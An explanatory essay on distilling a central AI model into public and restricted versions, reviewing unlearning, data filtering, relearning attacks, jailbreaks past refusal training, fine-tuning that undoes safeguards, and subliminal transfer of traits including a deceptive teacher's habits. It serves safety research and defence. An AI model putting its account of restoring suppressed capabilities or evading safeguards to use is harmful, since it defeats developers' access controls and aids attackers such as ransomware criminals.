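# Distilling a Central AI Model into Public and Restricted Versions

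## What is the arrangement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An AI developer that has trained a very capable model can keep it in-house as a central model and use it to make other models with different capabilities. Everyone can use the public version, which lacks certain dangerous skills. Trusted partners, meaning people and organisations that the developer has approved, get a restricted version that keeps those skills. One possible way to make these versions is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

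### The same request from two senders

Suppose a hospital's security team learns of a flaw in its patient records software. The team cannot take the server down tonight, so it sets up a workaround. It then asks an AI model for a program that exploits the flaw, so it can test the workaround on a copy of the system. A criminal who plans to encrypt the hospital's records and demand a ransom asks for the same program in the same words.

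The senders are invented, but real requests can be ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme for vetted security workers, gives nearly the same example, noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone about to fix the code or someone about to attack it. Hospitals have reasons to ask, since some medical devices cannot be patched. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviews a KU Leuven researcher about protecting such devices by other means.

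Writing the exploit is a dual-use capability, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Defining the skill more carefully cannot separate the two uses, because the hospital and the criminal need the same skill.

A model could easily refuse to help both the security team and the criminal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this the trivial way to make a model harmless and reject it because the model would no longer be helpful. Refusing both may not make the hospital much safer either, since the criminal can look for another tool while the security team probably has to stay within the rules.

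Answering both was easier to defend when models were bad at this work. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, and Quest Diagnostics then published a whitepaper on the model. According to *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the whitepaper reports that people with limited security training used the model to produce working exploits overnight. If so, a developer that answers everyone is giving exploits to people who could not have written them themselves.

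Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a model can't work out who is asking from the conversation alone. In Wybitul's example, a vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so does someone trying to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Whatever a legitimate user types about their job or purpose, an attacker can type too. A system that judges by content therefore turns away some legitimate users (over-refusal) and helps some malicious ones (under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusal by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of technical questions that each look harmless.

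Wybitul proposes getting the missing facts from outside the conversation, through identity checks, institutional affiliations or biosafety certificates, and refusing requests in the grey zone until the user has supplied them. The overall burden looks small, since even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries, an estimate Wybitul derives from Anthropic's usage data. But the rule would presumably affect most of the people with a serious professional use for the answers.

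### Blocking a capability and removing it

A developer that wants the hospital and the criminal to get different results can leave the capability in the model and add safeguards. These include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and running classifiers, which are separate programs or models that label requests or answers so that the system can block the dangerous ones. The developer can instead attempt capability removal, which aims to make the model unable to do the task.

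The commercial example closest to the hospital case uses safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5 responds to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. It declines and offers defensive help if the user has default access, but writes the exploit if the user has vetted access. The model is capable of writing the exploit in either case, and its safeguards are looser for approved users.

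Removal is a much stronger claim than suppression. Shah and colleagues propose that a capability should count as removed only if restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Refusal training falls far short of this standard. They cite evidence that it works as a shallow wrapper around abilities the model acquired earlier, which helps explain why people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals. The literature often fails to distinguish removal from suppression. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), for instance, describes current practice as giving the public a model with restricted capabilities "removed or suppressed", although the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

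A criminal can try to talk a model into using a blocked capability, but if the model lacks the capability, he has to supply it from somewhere else. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns that a user can get around this kind of limitation by putting the missing knowledge into the prompt or by training the model further.

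Removing the capability is worse for the hospital than safeguards are. The public version cannot write an exploit, whatever credentials or explanation the hospital provides, so the hospital has to become a partner or go without.

Distillation is one possible way to do the removal. The developer chooses a large number of prompts, has the central model, called the teacher, answer them, and then trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. *TinyStories* (Mini, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes a project that offers a harmless example. In that project, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Very small models trained on those stories could write fluent stories with nearly perfect grammar, and their training data contained no examples of the many other things GPT-4 could do.

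The hope is that a developer could exclude dangerous skills just as selectively, for example by keeping exploits out of the teacher's answers so that the student does not learn to write them. But a model that writes stories is very different from a general assistant, which has to be good at programming and bad at writing exploits. The Frontier Model Forum classifies distillation as an exploratory method. It gives the example of a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and adds that nobody knows how well this would stop the harmful capability from being reconstructed.

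A developer can also leave the public version unchanged and build or concentrate a skill in a version for partners, rather than removing something from the full model to make the public version. OpenAI described a security model of April 2026 partly in these terms. In the announcement quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026), the company said that the model both lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate security work and "enables new capabilities", such as analysing compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, released the following month, is a less clear case, because OpenAI says it trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability.

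Subtraction is also riskier when it fails, because the public version keeps the dangerous skill while its developer believes it is gone. If addition fails, the partners get a disappointing product but the public is no worse off. Addition does not, however, remove dangerous skills that the public version already has, such as writing exploits.

### How the idea developed

The idea of controlling access to a model is older than the idea of making separate models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way of deploying AI in which the developer keeps the model and offers users a controlled, arm's-length interaction with it. This requires "use controls", which determine who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities, and "modification and reproduction controls", which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. In an early case, OpenAI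 let approved users reach GPT-3 over the internet but did not let them download it.

Shevlane argues that when technical know-how is shared, there is no point at which a user has learned enough to do good but too little to do harm. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all. Shevlane prefers to control the user. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could vet its users rather than strip medical text from the training data.

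That is slightly at odds with the idea of a safe public version. If know-how about software flaws has no sweet spot, then no single model can help the hospital test its workaround without also helping the criminal. By making two versions, the developer accepts this and stops looking for a sweet spot within one model. It instead gives the whole skill to some people and none of it to others.

In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of Mini's post, one reader suggested a different arrangement, in which a company would keep its strong model private and let customers submit specifications for their tasks. For each task, the company would use the strong model to generate a custom dataset, train a small, narrow model on it, check both the dataset and the small model for safety, and give the customer the small model, including its weights. (The weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever holds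 them can run and retrain the model.) Making a dataset is at least a bounded job that people can supervise, and the reader thought this arrangement might be safer than letting customers query the strong model directly, particularly if that model was not well aligned, meaning that it did not reliably do what its developer intended.

This is close to the distillation arrangement. It differs greatly from structured access because the customer owns a model that nobody can take back or stop them from modifying, so all the safety has to come from what the narrow model cannot do.

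*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considered requiring users to prove their identity or profession before they could access dual-use capabilities, and called such proposals "currently hypothetical". In spring 2025, Shah and colleagues described the two-version scheme in general form. For a dual-use capability X, most users get Model[no-X], and users who have passed a review get Model[with-X].

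They describe two ways to keep the models apart. In one, Model[with-X] is widely available, and a permission check runs whenever the system detects an attempt to use X. That lets far more people use the better model for ordinary work, but the safeguard depends entirely on detecting those attempts, and "Model[no-X]" is only Model[with-X] with a permission check on X. In the other, the developer makes a Model[no-X] that lacks the capability, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data (data filtering) or by further training meant to remove the capability (unlearning). Approved users reach Model[with-X] through a separate secured endpoint, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested for biology.

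The obvious objection to truly separate models is their cost. Wybitul grants that they resist attack well because they lack the forbidden knowledge, but thinks they are impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise calls separately trained models the gold standard but says they are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest systems. Distillation could reduce this cost but not eliminate it, since each capability profile (the set of capabilities a version has) would still need its own student model.

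Companies went ahead with the access half of the arrangement anyway. By mid-2025, papers such as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had argued for differential access, which means giving defenders better tools than attackers. OpenAI opened its programme for security workers in February 2026. About a year and a half earlier, the authorisation idea was still considered hypothetical. Newer proposals go further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the most capable systems behind identity checks, logging and revocable access, and would set a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

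### What has to go right

For the hospital to get its exploit and the criminal to get nothing, three conditions have to hold together.

**The public version must lack the capability.** The criminal can open an ordinary account and try a thousand phrasings. If the public version can write the exploit but usually doesn't, he may get it without posing as a partner, and careful vetting of partners achieves very little.

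**The developer must choose its partners well.** It could mistakenly admit a criminal or leave out a hospital, and the second mistake has already caused complaints. When Anthropic gave infrastructure and software firms private access to Mythos, hospital technology chiefs asked why they were not included. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes one, from Baptist Health South Florida, who wanted health systems to work with the AI companies alongside the security firms. If a hospital is outside the programme and the public version cannot help it, it is in the same position as if the developer refused everyone.

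**The capability must not leak.** A criminal might steal a partner's login or the model's weights. He might also train his own model on the model's answers, which is distillation without the developer's permission. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* compares the risk with the abuse of Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, which companies built for legitimate security testing and criminals later adopted. A developer can close a partner's account within minutes of noticing misuse, but it cannot recall a copy of the model running on someone else's machine.

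## Can distillation pass on some capabilities and leave others behind?

In small experiments, distillation can pass on some capabilities and leave others behind, but only if the teacher no longer displays the unwanted skill and the student starts from weights that don't already contain it. The main experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, with Korean and multiplication as stand-ins for dangerous skills. They don't show whether distillation could remove exploit writing from a good programming assistant.

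### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In classic distillation, the teacher and the student process the same text, and training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The engineer found a flaw in the server and decided to", and the vocabulary has only three words.

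| Next word | Teacher | Student at first | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| patch | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| report | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| exploit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each word, divide the teacher's probability by the student's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the teacher's probability. Then add up the results:

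KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(w) × ln[T(w) / S(w)]

At first this comes to 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851. After some training it is 0.0227, and it would reach zero only if the student's column were identical to the teacher's. The student's loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, adds up the divergence over every position n in the text:

L = Σₙ KL(Tₙ ‖ Sₙ)

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) write the loss as −Σ T(w) × ln S(w) and note that minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence. In the example, their version of the loss starts at 0.887. The teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, accounts for 0.802 of this, and the divergence accounts for the remaining 0.085.

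Ordinary pretraining uses only the word that came next. Distillation on probabilities gives the student more information at each position, for example that the teacher assigns "report" twice the probability of "exploit".

Many developers now use a looser form of distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's written answers. If the teacher writes "patch", the student's loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.693, and that answer gives the student no information about the other two words. The student can still learn the teacher's preferences from many answers, because "patch" will appear in about seventy of every hundred, but this takes more data.

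In a third variant, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared this variant with training on written answers and found that it passed on a teacher's preferences in fewer training steps.

The choice matters when a developer wants to leave something out. If the student trains on written answers, the developer can delete every answer containing "exploit", leaving "patch" and "report" in a ratio of seven to two. Deleting text is not enough if the student trains on probabilities, because even where the sentence continues with the harmless word "patch", the targets still include the teacher's 0.10 for "exploit". The developer has to change the teacher or edit its probabilities to remove it.

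### Two students with the same answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether a student can match a teacher's behaviour and still have a skill that the teacher lacks. In the language experiment, they wanted the model to keep English and lose Korean. In the arithmetic experiment, they wanted it to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

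Each experiment used a reference model trained in both skills. The language model had 100 million parameters (weights) and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. An "oracle" of the same design trained on the English alone. It represents ideal removal because it never learned Korean. The arithmetic models were larger, at about 300 million parameters, and their oracle trained on addition, subtraction and English text.

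The oracle was then the teacher for two students, one that started as a copy of the reference model, with Korean already in its weights, and one that started from random weights. Both trained with the KL loss on English and Korean text. On the Korean text, they learned to reproduce the predictions of a model that had never been trained on the language. The loss fell close to zero for both students, so they gave nearly the same probabilities as the oracle and as each other.

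Lee's team then ran a relearning test on all three models, fine-tuning each on the removed domain to see how quickly the capability returned. They trained for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The result can depend heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so they tried ten rates and, at each stage, recorded the result from the rate that restored the most capability.

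The student that started as a copy of the reference model recovered the unwanted skill quickly. The student that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. This happened in both experiments and at every learning rate.

The test measures how quickly a model learns the skill, since any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text. Even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication, reached about 50% under this test. The oracle shows how much training it takes to learn the skill from scratch, so comparing other models with it comes close to Shah and colleagues' standard for removal.

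Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same outputs. Similarly, a person who speaks Korean could, with good acting, give the same answers in an interview as someone who has never heard it, but a week of lessons would make the difference obvious. The student with random weights had no Korean to suppress. A copy of the reference model does, and it can match the oracle through fairly small changes that stop its Korean from reaching the output. Those changes are easy to reverse.

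So a developer that asks its public version for a thousand exploits and gets none has learned how the model behaves, but the model may still be able to write them. Lee and colleagues tested only retraining. A model that resists retraining seems likely to resist jailbreaks too, but their experiments don't measure this.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

In practice no oracle is available, and a developer that had one could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore made a substitute by applying ordinary unlearning to the reference model, and used it as the teacher.

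They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the model's loss on unwanted text while lowering it on wanted text. Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on unwanted text, so each word in the three-word example would get one third. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on unwanted text.

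These methods greatly changed the models' behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to about 1%, but also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. However, the models quickly regained the lost skills in the relearning test, as the student copied from the reference model had.

The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a new student with random weights, using all of the original training text. These students relearned much more slowly than their teachers had, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted data. The unlearning had required labeling less than 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, and the distillation required no labels.

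RMU on arithmetic was the weakest case. The unlearned teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% on multiplication and division. Its student relearned faster than the other students. If the teacher still shows traces of a skill, the student can learn from them.

### Damaging the old model instead of starting a new one

A student that starts with random weights has to learn everything again, which in these experiments took as many training steps as the original model had. Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) as a way to use less compute. The developer unlearns the skill, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and then repairs the copy by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it.

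The damage follows a simple rule, applied to every weight:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight in the unlearned model, θ′ is the same weight after the damage, and N is a random number of the kind developers use to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old weight disappears, and the noise scale β sets how much randomness replaces it. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts with entirely random weights, like a new network.

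The researchers varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, keeping β at 0.1. They repaired each damaged model until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill or had gone through the training data once. Raising α did more damage, which made relearning slower but repair longer. For language, the tradeoff between the two was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

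At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also held up better than three other methods (SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL) when the relearning test grew from 40 steps to 500.

Both figures come from the small language and arithmetic tasks. The compute figure counts only training steps, so it leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher during distillation. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text. With a teacher of the same size, 60–80% of the steps would therefore take about 80–107% of the computation, unless the developer had saved the teacher's probabilities from an earlier run. This does not affect the reduction in labelling, but that reduction may depend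 on the task. Korean is very easy to tell from English, so a few examples are enough to define the target for an unlearning method, whereas defensive security work is much harder to tell from offensive work.

The team saw some of this difficulty with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons. The benchmark comes with texts to forget and texts to keep, but the two sets differ in many incidental ways. The researchers suspected that the unlearning methods were picking up on these differences, so they had another model rewrite the texts as questions and answers in a common format.

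For this test they used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and damaged it more gently, with α = 0.25 and β = 0. UNDO slowed relearning for both biology and cyber questions compared with unlearning alone. But the repaired models averaged nearly 5% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and UNDO's overall balance between forgetting and general ability was about the same as that of other methods, whereas it had been clearly better on the small tasks.

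Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They repaired Gemma on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training, whereas repair at α = 0.6 had needed about 35% of the training data in the language task and 20% in arithmetic. With so little repair, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 0.55 in the original to 0.49 at α = 0.25, 0.37 at α = 0.35 and 0.25 at α = 0.6, which is what random guessing would get. A large developer could run a much longer repair, which might well work, but that is still a prediction.

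### How much a relearning test proves

The result of a relearning test depends on how it is run and what data the attacker has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several versions of the test on the same unlearned models. With one standard optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), none of the models recovered anything. Even a model that had never trained on the forgotten material learned nothing, so the test was too weak. Another optimiser ruined every model's general performance. The most effective attacks included examples of the forgotten material, and some models that seemed robust without those examples recovered most of what they had lost when the attacker used them.

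A developer could therefore pass its own test by choosing a weak one, perhaps without realising it. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by trying many learning rates and, on WMDP, seven attack set-ups. They found that other methods often withstood some attacks and failed against others. Someone with more data or a better idea could still devise a stronger attack than any they tried.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, draws a gloomier conclusion than the paper does. Networks learn weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities, so a developer can't cut out a skill as a separate part. Removing it means rebuilding the structure that supports it, and the author sees no reason why that should take little compute. In this view, researchers who look for robust unlearning that takes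 little compute may be pursuing an incoherent goal, because unlearning requires damaging the network, and even heavy damage does not guarantee success.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is a partial counterexample, as it claims almost irreversible forgetting without training a new student. In one test, the researchers took a model that had unlearned facts on five topics and retrained it on two of them to see whether the facts on the other three would come back. The model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on those three topics after 200 steps, and 9 after 1,000 steps. An earlier method did much worse in a milder test, where the model's score on the forgotten facts rose from 15% to 58%.

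The recovery from 3 to 9 correct answers is small, which is evidence against the strongest reading of the bitter lessons. But a list of facts is probably easier to isolate than a skill. Exploit writing draws on programming, knowledge of operating systems and the ability to find mistakes, all of which the public version has to keep. The shared structure described in the bitter lessons seems more plausible for exploit writing than for facts on five topics.

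### Is this just filtering by another route?

One reader of Lee's paper objected that unlearning followed by distillation is much the same as filtering the data with a classifier. An unlearned model roughly produces noise on text that looks harmful and predicts as before on everything else, so its student gets noise as targets on harmful text and normal targets elsewhere. The developer could get the same effect by labelling a small amount of text, training a classifier on it, and using the classifier to select which tokens the student should skip.

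One of the paper's authors answered that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering. That isn't an advantage, because a filtering classifier would also need only a small labelled sample and could then label the rest. A better answer was that harmful knowledge can show up in a teacher's probabilities on harmless text. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants to keep one location secret. The developer removes every sentence that mentions it, but keeps a harmless sentence that names the other city. Where that name appears, the teacher assigns a high probability to both cities. The student learns the secret from those probabilities, even though no filter would have flagged the sentence. A teacher that had unlearned the secret might have given the secret city a lower probability there too.

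The critic doubted that current unlearning methods do this. If a method such as RMU leaves the model almost unchanged on text that looks harmless, the secret will leak from the unlearned teacher as well. Neither side had run the experiment that would settle the question. Lee's team did report a failure in a small test with children's stories. They unlearned a teacher's ability to write stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a student, which easily relearned about trees. Filtering the stories before any training would have prevented this.

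The objection makes the method less novel, but it isn't a reason to give up on selective distillation. A classifier that chooses the student's targets would serve a developer just as well if it worked. The city example also shows that the developer has to check more than the training text, because a teacher that still has the skill can pass on part of it wherever the student trains on the teacher's probabilities.

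### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A stranger kind of leak is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love cats and then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They deleted any answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

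Cloud's team gave a mathematical explanation for this. If the teacher and student began with the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about. In their experiments, the effect did not appear between models that began with different weights. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues from this result that hidden traits will not pass to a student with fresh weights.

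That now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues found subliminal transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. They trained students on numbers from a teacher biased towards an animal, and control students on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, with a median gain among those students of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students did so, and their median gain was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1.

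Training on probabilities made the difference smaller. In one set of tests, students with different starting weights acquired the preference about as well as students built from the teacher's own model. In another, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These results are more relevant to Lee's method, which also trains on probabilities.

Much of the transfer in this setting may come from the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names. The text contained no bears, but the teacher still gave "bear" a raised probability at many positions, which is the same kind of leak as in the example of the two cities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the teacher's probabilities, the effect dropped sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared.

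Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with moderately sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard instructions from its training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but their model had 160 million parameters, while Nief's team used models with 4 and 7 billion, so both results may be right for the models tested.

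The more serious worry for a public version is that it will inherit the central model's tendencies. If the central model is biased or habitually deceives its users, the developer could remove every visible sign of this from the training answers and still pass some of it on, especially to a student built from the same base model. The size of this risk is uncertain because preferences for animals, trees and colours are very different from deception.

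A dangerous skill is less likely to transfer in this way. A student that comes to prefer cats could already write the word "cat", and training only made it more likely to do so. Writing an exploit takes many correct technical decisions in a row, and none of these experiments passed on a skill like that through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that a trait generally transfers only if researchers can also produce it by adding a single fixed direction to the model's internal activations. Adding a direction can bring out something the student already has, but it's hard to see how it could supply knowledge the student never learned. If the skill is only suppressed, as Korean was in the copy of the reference model, adding a direction might be enough to restore it.

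It is also unclear how a student with no prior training would behave, because all of Tang's students had at least some pretraining. Students taken from very early in pretraining picked up almost nothing from fully trained teachers. This is mildly encouraging, but a student that learns everything from its teacher moves past that stage as it trains. Dangerous skills can also pass through ordinary, relevant answers, a possibility OpenAI has studied for cyber skills.

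### What a new student costs

The case for distillation depends partly on its taking less compute than training each version from scratch. Busbridge and colleagues measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training data. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining if the student's training stayed below an amount that grew with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses, so that the compute used to train it did not all count toward one student. With enough data and compute, ordinary pretraining did at least as well.

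A developer with a central model easily meets the first requirement, and it gains more with every extra version it makes. But its most powerful model may not be the best teacher. Busbridge's team found that improving the teacher could eventually make the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that distillation saves more compute when copying what a model learned through reinforcement learning than when copying what it learned in pretraining. Developers first pretrain a base model on huge amounts of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to discover good solutions. Once it has found them, the developer can have it write out as many as needed and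 train the original base model to copy them, which takes far less compute. According to the post, copying what a model learned in pretraining should also take less compute than the original run, but it is unclear whether a fifth of the compute would be enough to reproduce a base model as good as GPT-4.5. A student that needs only some of the teacher's abilities might take substantially less compute to train.

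Distillation is cheapest when the student starts as the old base model, but that model still has everything it learned in pretraining, and Lee's experiments show that hidden skills are easily recovered from such weights. Starting from random weights avoids this problem but loses most of the saving. UNDO is a compromise between the two. One critic pointed out that it cost about 30% as much as training from scratch and gave half the robustness of filtering the data, and that 30% is a great deal of money for a large model. The critic later accepted that a cheap run with light damage to the weights could be useful as a trial before a full distillation.

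The extra cost is much lower for a developer that was going to train a new student anyway. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues argue that adding an unlearning step before distillation would cost little. They are probably right about the step itself, but the developer would still have to make sure that later training did not teach the skill again, since developers often distil the base model first and do the rest of the training afterwards.

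The compute needed to leave out a dangerous skill therefore depends largely on which stage of training produced it. If a model learned to write exploits mainly through reinforcement learning, the developer could go back to a base model that never had much of the skill and distill everything else into it with little compute. If the skill was already there after pretraining, the developer would need a new or heavily damaged student model and would have to repeat most of its training.

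## What other methods give one developer several models with different capabilities?

The most reliable way to make a model without a dangerous skill is to leave the relevant material out of its training data, but every version then needs its own training run. Other methods share most of the training between versions. A developer can fine-tune copies of a filtered base model for different partners, attach small adapters to it, or train a single model with parts that switch off. Unlearning takes little extra compute, but fine-tuning easily reverses it. Researchers have tested these methods mainly with multiple-choice questions and by measuring how well models predict specialist text, so the results don't show directly whether a public version could still write an exploit.

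### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. More than 90% of documents passed, so a slower classifier only had to read the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

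The filtered models did no better than chance on biological weapons questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The models still showed substantial resistance when the researchers fine-tuned them on text from the removed field for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

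One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, though the same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models. Many customers fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could restore a suppressed skill without meaning to.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP benchmark's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its texts and questions, which cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

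A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could make use of this weakness by keeping dual-use information in a database that the model can access only when it is working for trusted users. A single filtered model would then serve everyone. This would probably work better for facts about viruses than for exploit writing, where much of the difficulty is in applying the facts.

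Anthropic found a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models on the remaining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the paper reports as a 33% reduction. The researchers chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on harmless tests. A stricter filter might remove more harmful knowledge but make the model somewhat worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

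Their study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. One classifier did best at sorting AI-written test documents. But when the researchers used it as a second stage in the real filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

A harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

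Token filtering was also much harder to undo. To restore the largest model to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

The filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, which a public version would need to decline instead. Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This result contradicts some researchers' earlier worry that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

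Filtering seems to work less well at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can be rude, or try to help with a crime, without any precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents. If so, filtering is a poor way to make a model honest or polite, even though it is a good way to remove facts about pathogens.

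### Branches and adapters

Branching avoids most of the compute needed to train every version separately. The developer trains one base model on filtered data, makes copies, and fine-tunes each copy on a different restricted domain, mixing in general text so that the copies keep their existing capabilities. The base model can be the public version because it was not trained on the restricted material.

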